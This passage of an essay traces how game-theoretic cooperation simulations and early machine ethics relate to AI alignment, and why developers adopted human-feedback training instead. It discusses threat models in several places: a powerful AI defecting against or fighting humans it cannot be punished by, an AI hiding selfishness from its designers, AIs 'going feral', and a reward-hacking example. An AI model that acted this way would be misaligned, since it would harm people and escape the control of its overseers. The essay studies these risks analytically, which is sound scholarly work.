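With these payoffs, cooperation can be an equilibrium once w reaches about 0.72. But if the other player is equally likely to use grim trigger or constant defection, grim trigger is the better choice only when w is above about 0.82. This second threshold fits the large fall in constant defection between w = 0.75 and w = 0.9.

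The same three strategies made up the majority in 15 of the 17 treatments for which Dal Bó and Fréchette report strategies. People therefore do use tit for tat, though they often prefer a less forgiving strategy. Win-stay, lose-shift, which did best in Nowak and Sigmund's later simulation, was never common, but these experiments had no noise, so they did not test it under the conditions in which it had succeeded.

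### What a possibility proof is worth

Arnold argues that simulations like Axelrod's prove only that it is logically possible for certain assumptions to produce cooperation. The necessary conditions may never occur in nature, or something else may be responsible for the cooperation we see. Axelrod himself had described simulations as existence proofs, but Arnold objects that Axelrod went on to draw general lessons from them.

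Arnold thinks a possibility proof can still be useful if it reveals something surprising. Edward Lorenz's weather simulations did this in the 1960s by showing that tiny changes in the starting conditions could lead to completely different outcomes. Arnold finds Axelrod's result much less surprising, because the folk theorem had already shown that cooperation could be an equilibrium. This seems a little harsh, since the theorem does not show that a mixed population would ever reach that equilibrium.

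A possibility proof can also help if no other explanation is available. Gregor Mendel could not observe genes, but his theory explained why yellow peas outnumbered green ones by three to one in the second generation, and no other theory explained this as simply. Cooperation usually has several competing explanations, as was the case with the sticklebacks.

Finally, researchers may be able to find the mechanism in the real world. *What's wrong with social simulations?* (Arnold, 2014) uses Schelling's model of segregation as the example. Social scientists can ask families what mix of neighbours they would accept, and a rough answer is good enough, because the model produces segregation across a wide range of preferences. Axelrod's results, by contrast, can change with small differences in the payoffs or the opponents, so rough measurements are of little use.

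Arnold, who had written a book of such simulations himself, also accuses modellers of ignoring the lack of tests. He says they justified new models by citing earlier ones, without mentioning any evidence. The problem extended beyond simulations of cooperation. Arnold cites a survey of 279 articles with agent-based models, which simulate many interacting individuals. In 65 percent of the articles, the researchers had not fully checked both the model's mechanisms and its results against the real system.

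Hoffmann (2000), in *Twenty Years on*, defends Axelrod's approach as a way to identify the conditions that favour cooperation. He reviewed simulations that varied seven of Axelrod's assumptions and found that conditional cooperation evolved in many of them, though not always as tit for tat. Conditional cooperation did better when players imitated their neighbours, for instance, and worse in knockout contests, where a player has to beat its opponent to survive. Hoffmann claimed that the framework applied to "a host of realistic scenarios", but the only one he cited was Milinski's stickleback study. Milinski had stopped relying on Axelrod's model three years earlier.

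The laboratory evidence supports Hoffmann's defence better than the evidence from fish does. Repetition, how much a player loses by being exploited, and expectations about other players all affect cooperation roughly as the theory predicts. But game theorists could derive most of these predictions without a tournament. The experiments give much less support to the claims that depended most on the tournaments, such as the advice to be forgiving.

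Fields replies in *Empirical Support and Relevance for Models of the Evolution of Cooperation* that Arnold's standard is too strict. He points to Samuel Bowles and Herbert Gintis, who used ethnographic, biological and psychological evidence to build their models of how cooperation evolved. Their work shows that modellers can take evidence seriously, although realistic assumptions do not guarantee a correct result.

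Fields thinks a different criticism survives. Every simulated player starts out able to cooperate or defect, so the models can show how cooperation lasts but not what kind of body or mind a creature needs to cooperate at all. Laboratory subjects also begin with two clear options, and they usually play against strangers. *Observational evidence that economic reciprocity pervades self-organized food co-operatives* (2025) notes that people facing real dilemmas often know each other already, and that it can be hard to tell whether they need to resist temptation or merely coordinate. It reports reciprocity among members of food co-operatives too, where no experimenter had set the payoffs.

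## How much of this work reached AI alignment?

Very little of this work reached the methods developers use to train AI models. Three well-known alignment papers, published between 2016 and 2022, cite nothing by Axelrod, Danielson or Skyrms. The simulations had more influence on machine ethics, where several early researchers knew them well but doubted that anyone could evolve a moral machine. Researchers who study cooperation between learning programs still use Axelrod's game, and alignment researchers cite some of these cooperation studies.

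### How machine ethics received the simulations

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006) introduced machine ethics to computer scientists as a new field. It described attempts to build moral machines as beginning with Danielson's "virtuous robots for virtual games". But its recent examples, all from a 2005 symposium, used other methods. One was a learning program that weighed conflicting duties in cases of informed consent, and another was a mechanized version of deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission.

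The same three people had drawn on the simulations more heavily a year earlier. Four of the twelve references in Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) belong to this tradition: Axelrod's 1981 article with the biologist William Hamilton, Danielson's 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, his 1998 volume on rationality, morality and evolution, and Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract*. Their paper's main title is also *Artificial Morality*, but they used the term for the project of designing agents that act as if they were moral, and their definition no longer included whether such an agent would outscore an amoral rival.

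The 2006 article divides the possible methods into top-down and bottom-up. A top-down designer writes an ethical theory, such as Kant's or the utilitarians', into the program. A bottom-up designer sets up learning or evolution and hopes that moral behaviour will result. One bottom-up option the article names is genetic algorithms, which Axelrod had used to breed his seventy-gene strategies.

The top-down method is difficult to carry out. A utilitarian machine, for example, would have to work out the consequences of everything it might do, and the consequences of any action are practically endless. Allen and colleagues take this point from a 2000 paper by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser.

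In their 2000 paper, Allen, Varner and Zinser also considered how to test a moral machine. In their Moral Turing Test, a judge reads pairs of descriptions of real actions, one by a person and one by a machine, with identifying details removed. If the judge picks out the machine more often than chance, the machine fails. They saw that matching human beings might be too low a standard. The test does not measure what the machine gains by its actions, which is all that a tournament scores.

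Wallach (2007) wrote that if natural selection built some moral tendencies into human beings, as many game theorists and evolutionary psychologists believe, engineers might be able to evolve them again in artificial creatures. But complex agents are difficult to evolve inside a computer, and it is hard to specify what the computer should select for. Wallach asked how you would describe the survival of the "most moral."

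Axelrod and Danielson did not have to answer that question, because they judged their programs by points and hoped the cooperative or moral ones would earn the most. An engineer can't rely on the highest-scoring program being cooperative or moral. Axelrod's genetic algorithm sometimes bred strings that exploited a weak opponent, and Danielson's best agent exploited anyone who cooperated unconditionally.

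Wallach also worried that greed may be essential to evolution. Computers may have a moral advantage because they have no base motives unless somebody programs them in, but evolving them might remove that advantage.

Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) raised two more doubts. One is that we know very little about the conditions in which human morality evolved, so any attempt to repeat the process will probably be sensitive to things nobody can control. The simulations support this, since Axelrod's norm against cheating collapsed when Galan and Izquierdo changed only the rule for copying successful players.

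The other doubt is that moral capacities evolved in a virtual environment may not work well in the physical world. Danielson replied in his 2009 review of *Moral Machines* that many programs never have to deal with the physical world. He thought a program that respects privacy should be easier to build than a robot that does, because one can log access to data and tag the records. His reply is fair, but it doesn't address the first doubt, which applies to software as much as to robots.

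### What Danielson wanted by 2009

In his review, Danielson praised a project by Luís Moniz Pereira and Ari Saptawijaya rather than arguing for evolving moral machines. The project started from people's judgments about trolley cases, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone sacrifices one. Many of these judgments are much the same across populations and fit the principle of double effect, which roughly permits causing harm as a side effect of doing good but not as the means to it.

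Pereira and Saptawijaya wrote this principle as a logic program that looks ahead to the results of each choice. Danielson liked that people can understand the reasons such a program gives. His own robots of 1992 were also logic programs with hand-written principles, but he had defended those principles by showing that the robots using them won. Pereira and Saptawijaya's principle rests on what people already believe, which is closer to the surveys Danielson had since turned to.

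He also questioned whether robots always need a morality. An elevator is in effect a robot train, but its shaft keeps people off the track, so trolley problems never arise. In other cases a human operator can stay in control, as surgeons do with surgical robots.

Danielson still considered incentives, however. He pointed out that trucks increasingly carry data recorders while few private cars do. A company that owns a fleet wants to know what its drivers are doing, but a private owner would only be collecting evidence against himself, and building a better recorder would not change that.

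Danielson's last disagreement with Wallach and Allen is harder to reconcile with his earlier work. They wanted to model machine morality on human morality. He objected that human ethics treats all moral agents as equals, whereas robots are expendable. A soldier may be able to plead self-defence after killing a civilian, but a robot can't. He thought our experience with dogs would be a better guide, since a dog can learn to follow some rules but remains its owner's responsibility.

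The two players in a Prisoner's Dilemma are equals, with the same moves and payoffs. If Danielson was right about dogs, his own tournaments were a poor model of how robots should treat people, though we might still learn something from them about how robots should treat one another.

### A change of label

Danielson's book still appears in the machine ethics literature, but it is sometimes classed as a rule-based approach. *Learning Machine Morality through Experience and Interaction* (Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi, 2023) arranges methods on a spectrum from hand-written rules to learned behaviour and lists the book among top-down systems of logical rules. It describes Danielson's players as strategies "conditioned on the opponent's last move". This describes tit for tat, but Danielson's best-known agents played a single round, so there was no last move.

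The top-down label is partly right, because Danielson wrote each agent's principle by hand. But he used a tournament to find out which principle did best. The publisher also stresses the "testing and copying of principles" in its description of his book, and principles that spread by being copied emerge from the bottom up.

"Bottom-up" now refers more to learning than to evolution. *Ethics by Agreement in Multi-agent Software Systems* (2019) describes the bottom-up approach as evolving moral behaviour with techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions are rewarded. Tennant and colleagues also count training on human feedback as bottom-up. This puts a central method of alignment practice in a category that once featured genetic algorithms, which makes the two look more closely related than they are.

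Some philosophers still take the older idea seriously. Soon after Danielson's book came out, Philipps connected it with artificial life, the study of simulated organisms that compete and adapt. In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) returns to artificial life as a way to evolve moral agents. Stenseke's thesis also recommends building moral machines from the bottom up, but with close attention to the human practices they will take part in. Axelrod's and Danielson's abstract games leave those practices out.

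### Who cites the simulations

Reference lists give a rough idea of whether alignment researchers used any of this work. The table below compares the two early machine ethics papers with three papers on alignment.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2016) set out a research programme for preventing accidents with machine learning. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike, Brown and colleagues trained programs by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai and colleagues trained a language model to criticise and revise its own answers using written principles.

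| | References | Axelrod | Danielson | Skyrms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Allen, Wallach and Smit (2006) | 12 | No | Yes | No |
| *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | 170 | No | No | No |
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* | 45 | No | No | No |
| *Constitutional AI* | 26 | No | No | No |

This is only a spot check, and citation is an imperfect sign of influence. Researchers can pick up an idea from a textbook or a colleague without citing its source, or cite a book they haven't used. Some papers also cite only recent work. The oldest dated reference in *Constitutional AI* is from 2017, so a citation of Axelrod there would be surprising.

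The other two alignment papers do cite older work. Christiano and colleagues cite a 1952 article on ranking things by comparing them in pairs, and Amodei and colleagues go back as far as a 1923 article on agricultural experiments. Their omission of the simulations is therefore stronger evidence that the simulations had little influence on them.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* has a section on other communities that work on related problems. It covers engineers who verify aircraft systems, futurists who worry about superintelligence, and researchers on privacy, fairness and security. It even mentions a 1994 proposal to formalize Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, that robots must not harm humans. But it does not list machine ethics among the communities.

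A little related work does appear. Amodei and colleagues cite an early version of Andrew Critch's result on cooperation between programs with limited resources. They list it among papers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and describe the institute's work as more philosophical than their own and not much focused on modern machine learning.

They also cite experiments with genetic algorithms, but as a warning. In one, researchers tried to evolve a circuit that would keep time and instead got a radio that picked up signals from a nearby computer. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted. Axelrod had been pleased when his genetic algorithm found strategies that no human entrant had thought of, but such surprises can be a serious problem for an engineer who has to use the result.

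Christiano and colleagues cite a different kind of evolutionary computing, called interactive evolution, in which people decide what survives. One project they cite bred pictures online, and another bred ways of playing Super Mario. Interactive evolution offers a practical answer to Wallach's question about selecting the "most moral", because a person can choose between two candidates without defining what makes one better.

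Christiano and colleagues' method also relies on people's choices, but it doesn't breed anything. A second program learns to predict which of two video clips people will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. With 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour, they taught a simulated robot to do backflips. They could judge a backflip by eye and didn't have to work out whether robots that did backflips would outcompete the others.

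### Learning programs in Axelrod's game

Research on social dilemmas is closer to the simulations. These are games like the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which players who each pursue their own interest can all end up worse off. The players are now usually programs that learn during play. Tennant and colleagues write that programs trained only to raise their own score often learn to defect, citing a 2017 study by Joel Leibo and colleagues and a 1996 study by Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites. Skyrms's book also appeared in 1996, so this research is partly a successor to the philosophers' simulations and partly a contemporary of them.

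Q-learning is a common learning method. The program keeps a table of estimates of how much each move will earn in each situation, with later rewards counting less. In a repeated game, the situation is what the other player has done so far. The program usually makes the move with the highest estimate but occasionally tries one at random, and it updates the table based on what it earns.

Two such programs might end up defecting if both start by playing at random. With Axelrod's payoffs, cooperating then earns an average of 1.5 points a round and defecting earns 3, so both tables start to favour defection. By the time one program is ready to learn that cooperation can be returned, the other may have stopped cooperating.

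Cooperation fell at the start of Axelrod's evolutionary runs for the same reason, but there a few reciprocators could meet each other and spread. Two programs that learn only from each other have no wider population in which this can happen. One remedy is to let programs choose their partners, which Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi tried in 2020. Schüßler's simulations had relied on a similar mechanism, in which players could leave a partner who cheated.

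Tennant and colleagues are more interested in changing what the program is rewarded for. They add a moral reward to the points from the game, or replace the points with it, and use different rewards to represent different ethical theories. For instance, a designer could reward a program with the sum of both players' points, as a utilitarian might recommend. With Axelrod's payoffs, each move would then earn the program these rewards:

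| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 6 | 5 |
| **Defect** | 5 | 2 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, so this program no longer faces a dilemma. Axelrod had asked whether selfish players would come to cooperate, but here the designer makes the player unselfish, which is reasonable if the aim is a well-behaved machine.

But a selfish opponent can exploit this program in every round, taking 5 points and leaving it with nothing. Retaliating would only lower their combined score, from 5 points to the 2 they get when both defect. A designer who cares who gets the points must still answer Danielson's question about how a moral agent should treat amoral ones. The question matters in practice because a company can choose the rewards for its own programs but not for everyone else's.

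### Cooperative AI

In 2020 *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, by Dafoe, Hughes, Bachrach, Leibo and four others, proposed a field devoted to these problems. It called for machines that can cooperate with people and with one another, and for tools that help whole populations cooperate. It also aimed to connect AI research with "the broader scientific enterprise studying the problem of cooperation", a phrase that fairly describes what Axelrod had started.

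Dafoe and colleagues thought the abilities that cooperation requires include understanding others, communicating and making commitments. Danielson's agents had extreme forms of understanding and commitment, since each could read the other's program and neither could depart from its own. Dafoe and colleagues also included institutions, which the simplest tournaments leave out.

This work reached alignment researchers. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023), by Ji and colleagues, cites Dafoe and colleagues' paper and a study of formal contracts as a remedy for social dilemmas between learning programs. Such contracts serve the purpose that Hobbes gave to the sovereign. The survey does not cite Danielson.

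Some alignment proposals are even closer to the original simulations. The forum post *Morality as Cooperation Part II* imagines a group of mostly selfish intelligent agents facing payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and tries to base alignment on the advantages of cooperating. The post acknowledges that this does not yet solve the problem.

The simulations had little visible influence on how developers train models, and Danielson's in particular seem to have had almost none. They had more influence on AI research in general, where Axelrod's game remains a standard test for programs that learn together. The researchers who use it have mostly dropped the philosophers' argument that an egoist should be moral because moral agents win. They can choose what the programs are rewarded for, so they don't need to persuade an egoist to be moral.

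## Why did alignment practice take another route?

Developers took another route mainly because they could use human writing and judgments, but not a tournament, to specify what a machine should value. Another reason is that the simulations studied bargains between equals, whereas developers wanted a single system that would serve people. Three other explanations are that safety researchers distrusted evolution, that the simulations gave fragile results, and that the people involved worked in separate fields. Each explanation implies a prediction about what happened, and most of these predictions can be checked.

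### A partner who cannot hit back

Reciprocity makes an egoist cooperate only if the other player can punish cheating. In Axelrod's game both players can do this equally well, because they have the same payoffs. People and a very capable machine might not be equally able to punish each other.

Under Axelrod's stability condition, cooperation becomes harder to sustain as one side grows stronger. Suppose the weaker side plays grim trigger, so that a single defection ends cooperation for good. The stronger side then does at least as well by cooperating if w, the probability of another round, is at least (T − R)/(T − P), which here is 2/(5 − P). As the stronger side comes to need the weaker one less, P, its payoff from mutual defection, rises, and so does the minimum w.

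| What the stronger side gets per round once cooperation ends (P) | Lowest w at which cooperating pays | Average length of such a game |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.7 rounds |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 rounds |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 rounds |
| 2.5 | 0.80 | 5 rounds |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 rounds |
| 3 or more | None | |

When P is 3, the stronger side gets 5 points once and then the same 3 points a round that it would have got by cooperating, so it ends up 2 points ahead however long the game lasts. The weaker side may lose everything when cooperation ends, but its payoffs don't appear in the formula, so its losses don't restrain the stronger side.

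The top row could represent a machine that people can switch off if it defects, so that it gets nothing afterwards. The machine then has a reason to cooperate even in a very short game. But this depends on people keeping control of the machine.

In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) considered an AI that might defeat humanity but could not be confident of doing so. Shulman proposed that the most important factor is how much the AI expects to gain from cooperation compared with conflict. Suppose it would get 5 points by winning a fight, nothing by losing and 3 by cooperating. It should then fight only if its chance of winning is above 60 percent. A weaker AI therefore has less reason to fight, because it is less likely to win.

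The strong sometimes treat the weak fairly well without being forced to. A ruler who expects to tax the same people for decades does better if they prosper, and a ruler whose subjects can move to a neighbouring state has to offer them a reason to stay. But in both cases the weak still have something the strong want, which keeps P below R.

Gauthier's theory has the same difficulty, because it treats morality as a bargain from which everybody gains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractarianism, theories that base morality on such agreements all start from an initial situation, which includes where the parties stand if they fail to agree. That fallback has the same role as P. A party that loses nothing when the talks fail has no reason to make concessions. Gauthier did forbid bargainers to improve their position beforehand at one another's expense, but this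 rule protects only people with whom somebody wants to bargain.

Critics often say that a morality based on agreement must leave out animals, small children and people with severe mental disabilities, since they cannot agree to anything. In *Applied ethics*, Eggers calls this a misunderstanding, because Gauthier and other modern contractarians mean a purely hypothetical agreement. That is a good answer to the objection that some beings are unable to agree, but it doesn't obviously answer the objection from power, since a self-interested party to a hypothetical bargain would still ask what the others had to offer.

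If unequal power turned researchers away from the simulations, safety writers should have focused on a single powerful machine, and the simulations should have survived where the players were more nearly equal. Both predictions hold up. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), an early book-length work on AI safety, assumes as a precaution that people cannot constrain an advanced AI by force. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) discusses only one such AI and, for lack of space, leaves out the case where several compete. Researchers in cooperative AI, who study several agents at once, kept using Axelrod's game.

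When Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do backflips, the tournaments were of no use to them because the robot was not playing a game against them. Its only payoffs were the rewards they gave it, so they had no need to bargain with it. Unequal power does not explain what developers did in practice, since this robot was no threat to anybody.

### Would a machine choose to have a conscience?

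J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist, thought self-interest might lead even very powerful machines to be moral. In *Ethics for Machines*, Hall (2000) compared moral codes to grammars. On this theory, people are born ready to learn a code, and the codes evolve. A code spreads if societies prosper when their members follow it, even against their own interests and common sense. Hall expected robots with consciences to appear eventually and thrive for much the same reason.

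Hall did not want to wait for this. If AIs had to evolve a morality on their own, many societies of them would waste their time fighting and die out before any found a sound one. Hall wanted engineers to build in consciences from the start, but warned them against simply ordering machines to treat people as a special case, because a machine smarter than its makers would find a loophole. The machine would need an ethics as valuable to it as to us. This is very close to the Reconciliation Project, with a machine in place of Hobbes's Foole, so the egoist who wants a reason to be moral still appeared in writing about AI.

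In a 2007 talk with the same title, Hall added that once AIs help to design other AIs, those that promote their own ideas will have an advantage, so machines will become self-interested. But Hall also saw a "moral ladder" in Axelrod's experiments. The strategy that emerges from a population is often slightly nicer than the population it came from, although the nicest strategies would be "eaten alive" among the early ones. An AI that had read about this would not have to learn it by getting hurt. It could look for others that understood the ladder, and publish the source code of its goals to prove that it was trustworthy. Danielson's robots had offered one another the same kind of proof.

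Hall also compared cheating to a mistake made by early chess programs. They looked only a few moves ahead, so one might take a pawn with its queen and then lose the queen. Hall argued that a machine that plans only a little way ahead may likewise cheat without foreseeing the consequences, and that the more intelligent minds there are around it, the more likely they are to discover the cheating.

To add this to the stability condition, suppose that others notice each defection with probability d, that the machine keeps defecting until they do, and that nobody cooperates with it afterwards. Cooperating then does at least as well as defecting if w is at least 2/(2 + d(3 − P)). With P at 1, w has to be about 0.91 if others notice one defection in ten, but only 0.67 if they notice half. A machine that plans further ahead gives more weight to later rounds, which has the same effect as a higher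 w. Hall is therefore right that far-sighted machines have more reason to be honest when the machines around them are observant.

When P is 3, though, d makes no difference, because nobody who notices the cheating can make the machine worse off. Under Hall's argument, people are protected only if other machines would punish a machine for cheating people. They might do so if they took the cheating as a sign that the machine would cheat them next. But they might behave like Danielson's reciprocal cooperators, which cooperate reliably with one another and exploit anyone who never retaliates.

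Nowak and Sigmund's 1992 populations climbed in roughly this way, but the top of the ladder is less stable than Hall suggested, because unconditional cooperators can spread by chance and allow defectors to return.

Hall had cited the lower crime rate among people with higher IQs as partial evidence that intelligent machines might be more moral than we are. Muehlhauser and Helm objected that whatever explains this pattern in human brains and societies need not apply to a machine. They used "intelligence" to mean only the ability to achieve goals, whatever the goals are.

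Yudkowsky did not think a machine had to be an egoist. He knew about tit for tat but doubted that an AI would have much use for it. He imagined somebody punching a young AI in the nose. Having no instinct to hit back, the AI might decide to stand somewhere else next time, or ask whether the punch was necessary. Reading about tit for tat might give it the idea of retaliating, but could not show that retaliation would do any good. That would depend on how people responded, and a crowd that saw a machine hit a human would probably want to destroy it. In a footnote, Yudkowsky suggested that one of the programmers could punch the attacker instead, which would be just as good a deterrent.

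Yudkowsky argued that people are selfish because natural selection acted mainly on individuals, and that a mind designed by engineers would not be selfish unless something made it so. Engineers would therefore have no selfishness to suppress. His "Friendly AI" would care about people without expecting anything in return. Hall's argument still matters if engineers fail to build such a machine, or if somebody else builds a selfish one.

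### Points without content

Hall's theory had another weakness, unrelated to power. In a comment published as the Foresight Institute's *Critique of Josh Hall's 'Ethics for Machines'*, Peter Voss accused Hall of confusing description with prescription, and of never defining "group dynamism" or justifying it as a goal. Hall had partly admitted this. His theory equates the general good with a society's fitness or dynamism, and he conceded that it explains much less than other theories about what is good for an individual.

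Hall concluded that it was probably moral for corporations to exist, because societies with corporations have been more dynamic. But Hall's signs of a prosperous society included a large population and military power. By that standard, a moral code that made its followers successful conquerors would count as good.

The simulations have the same limitation, because the modeller decides in advance what earns a point. Suppose a developer has to decide whether an AI assistant should tell a frightened patient how poor the odds are. A tournament can help only after somebody has decided how much honesty and comfort are worth, and that decision is most of the moral problem.

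Yudkowsky gives a simpler example, an AI that controls a city's traffic and treats congestion as bad in itself. It might run over pedestrians to keep traffic moving, because nothing in it represents running people over as bad, not because it had judged traffic more important than people. Playing thousands of rounds against other traffic controllers would not correct this unless someone had included pedestrians in the score.

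Agents might evolve better values in an environment where they succeed only if they cooperate with others, including weaker ones. To build one, designers would have to solve Wallach's problem of defining what to select for, and their definition would have to hold up against agents looking for ways around it. This could easily be as hard as specifying the machine's goals directly.

To show how hard that is, Muehlhauser and Helm imagine a genie that will enforce any moral principles you give it, exactly as stated, throughout the universe. If you tell it to maximize pleasure, it might fill the universe with tiny minds that repeat a single pleasant experience. If you tell it to minimize human suffering, it might painlessly kill everyone. If you tell it to satisfy people's desires, it might rewire their brains so that they want only to lie on the ground.

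People also can't reliably report what they value. In one experiment that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, researchers showed men photographs of two women and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed each man the photograph he had chosen and asked him to explain his choice, but sometimes they secretly swapped in the one he had rejected. Very few of the men noticed. Some said they liked the woman's smile, even though the woman they had actually chosen looked solemn.

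If the simulations failed for lack of content, we would expect developers to have turned to methods that get content from people, and they did. Language models learn from human writing, in which people often praise, blame, apologize and argue about what is right. People who rate a model's answers then only have to choose between them, as Christiano and colleagues' raters did with video clips. The men in the photograph experiment chose faces easily and went wrong only when they had to explain their choices. But people who don't notice a swapped photograph may also not notice a plausible but wrong answer.

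Training on text also makes written principles far more useful. Bai and colleagues could ask a model to revise a harmful answer because the model had already learned much about how people use the word "harmful". Danielson's robots had no such vocabulary, so he had to express every principle as a rule about when to cooperate or defect.

The statistician I. J. Good had proposed something similar in 1982, ten years before Danielson's book. In a passage that Muehlhauser and Helm quote, Good imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people called ethical, and of ethical discussions, and having it work out general theories from them. Nobody could build such a machine at the time. Danielson still had no practical way to make his programs learn values from text when he wrote them, but one existed by the time developers needed it.

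### Distrust of evolution

Several early safety writers warned against evolving AIs. Yudkowsky, who headed his conclusion on the subject "Evolution is Not Safe", argued that evolution preserves only the traits that affect success. If AIs competed in chess tournaments, they would evolve an instinct to protect their pawns but none to protect their own memory, which no opponent attacks. Winning at chess would replace any other goals they started with. Concern for people would disappear too, unless the tournaments tested for it, and Yudkowsky doubted that any set of tests could cover as many situations as the real world.

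Yudkowsky also thought evolution would be inefficient once a machine could think. Suppose the machine has 1,000 units of computing power and needs 10 to test each change to its design. It could test 100 random changes, ten changes after using 90 units to think about each, or one change after using 990. He expected thinking to be the better use of computing power for anything larger than a small piece of code.

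But he wrote that a tournament would "probably work out okay" if it protected the AIs' goals from mutation, tested the AIs for friendliness and made survival depend only on how well they did their tasks. He still preferred not to use evolution at all.

In 2004 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued more broadly that evolution might go on producing complex and intelligent beings while eliminating everything we value in our own lives. He suggested that preventing this might require worldwide coordination to change which traits succeed.

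Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, argued in 2023 that natural selection was likely to shape AI whether or not anyone chose it. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, sets out his reasoning before criticizing it. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, some variants do better than others, and offspring inherit the differences. AI systems vary, some succeed in the market, and developers copy their features into later systems. Selection usually favours selfishness, so Hendrycks expects the most successful AIs to be selfish. Kinship and reciprocity can make altruism advantageous among animals, but he doubts they would do so between people and machines that surpassed people in every way.

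Boudry and Friederich reply that animal breeding also meets all three conditions. People have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient by killing aggressive dogs or keeping them from breeding. They think AI development has so far been a form of domestication, since people decide which systems to build, copy and release. They do not think this makes AI safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs, and an army might select the AIs that kill most effectively. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs would be very dangerous if they "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control.

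A selfish AI might hide its selfishness to be selected. Boudry and Friederich answer that this assumes the AI is already selfish, when the argument was supposed to explain how it became selfish. For the process to count as natural selection, AIs would also have to grow a little more selfish in each generation without their designers responding. But designers, like breeders, can respond only to what they notice. Boudry and Friederich themselves quote Darwin's remark that "Man can act only on external and visible characters". Their reply works well against the claim that selection inevitably produces selfish machines, but less well against the worry that developers may select for machines that merely look obedient.

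Distrust of evolution is a poor explanation for why developers ignored the simulations. Hendrycks made his argument after developers had adopted training on human feedback and written principles. Danielson also wrote his best-known robots by hand rather than evolving them.

The safety writers had little influence over methods anyway. Muehlhauser and Helm also rejected proposals to have machines learn ethics from particular cases. They thought a machine might learn the wrong principle from its examples, and that a superintelligent one would create situations unlike any it had seen. They repeated an often-told story about an army neural network that seemed to recognize tanks hidden in a forest but had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy ones. They concluded that a machine's goals "must be explicit to be safe". Developers still made learning from examples a central method.

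Muehlhauser and Helm accepted some learning from people. They suggested that research on how machines could learn preferences might help, but they hoped to use it to work out what people would want if they knew more and had the desires they wished to have. That did not become standard practice either. If developers did not follow these writers on learning from cases, the same writers' doubts about evolution are unlikely to have decided the matter.

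### Fragile results

The simulations' results often changed when someone altered the opponents, the payoffs or the rule for copying. That probably didn't drive people away, because biologists, who knew the problems best, kept using such models. Some, including Dugatkin and Hammerstein, complained bitterly, but many responded to the criticism by fitting their models more closely to particular animals. García and Traulsen were still publishing evolutionary simulations of cooperation in 2025, and Pessina and colleagues modelled the decisions of cleaner fish in 2026.

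The dates also fit poorly with the idea that developers rejected the simulations as fragile. Galan and Izquierdo showed in 2005 that Axelrod's norm collapses, but the large rerun of his second tournament appeared only in 2025, long after developers had settled on other methods. Wallach and Allen raised a similar worry in 2009, but the alignment papers that don't mention the simulations don't give this reason. Researchers could have rejected the simulations as fragile only if they had first considered using them.

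Fragility also matters less when developers can inspect the finished product. If a training method works only some of the time, they can check whether the robot does a backflip and train it again if it doesn't. Tit for tat's victory would have helped an engineer only if the strategy also did well against opponents that Axelrod had never tested. The results did not hold up well enough for that, but developers probably had other reasons for never considering them.

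### Separate fields

The separation between fields may partly explain why Danielson's simulations had little influence on AI safety, but it doesn't explain why Axelrod's had little, because people who wrote about AI safety knew Axelrod's work. Hall's bibliography in 2000 includes Axelrod's book but nothing by Danielson or Gauthier. Hall also wrote that there had been "virtually no research in machine ethics at all", eight years after Danielson published *Artificial Morality*. Yudkowsky expected any reader to have heard of Axelrod's tournament. Muehlhauser and Helm mentioned contractarian theories, but only in a list of moral theories they had no space to consider.

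The best evidence that the two fields developed separately comes from research on programs that read each other's code. Barasz and colleagues used logic to arrive at PrudentBot, which is much the same agent as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator. Researchers who had started from Danielson's book would at least have known in advance that such an agent exploits unconditional cooperators.

But at least one prominent reader knew both Hall's approach, which drew on Axelrod, and Yudkowsky's, which set tit for tat aside. Eric Drexler, who chaired the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, strongly recommended Hall's paper, according to the institute's notice *"Ethics for Machines" paper*. He also wrote a few lines of praise for Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

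There is little direct evidence about money. Yudkowsky thought in 2001 that projects to evolve an AI might have ten times as much funding and hardware as their nearest rivals, because evolution was popular among academics. He was guessing about the future and had large engineering projects in mind, not philosophers' tournaments. Still, his guess does not support the idea that evolutionary work was too poorly funded or too unfashionable to compete.

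There is just as little evidence about careers. Artificial morality lost its main advocate when Danielson turned to surveys. His positions and projects show when he changed direction, but not whether he did so because of funding, a lack of interest from others or a change of mind.

Machine ethics provides a better test of whether contact between the fields mattered. Allen and Wallach knew Danielson's work well, yet the early working systems in machine ethics used other methods. Closer contact would probably have brought the simulations more citations, but is much less likely to have brought them more use.

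### Ranking the explanations

The simulations' lack of content matters most. Even if every developer had read Danielson, they would still have needed a way to show a model what an honest or helpful answer looks like. This explanation also accounts for the methods developers chose, while the other four are mainly possible reasons for avoiding the simulations.

The second most important reason is that the simulations and alignment research asked different questions. This difference explains why Axelrod's game survived in multi-agent research but almost nowhere else in AI safety. The difference also follows partly from the first reason, because a developer who can give a machine its values no longer needs to persuade an egoist. The argument from unequal power mattered to people thinking about future superintelligence, but it probably had little effect on how anyone trained the models of 2017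 or 2022.

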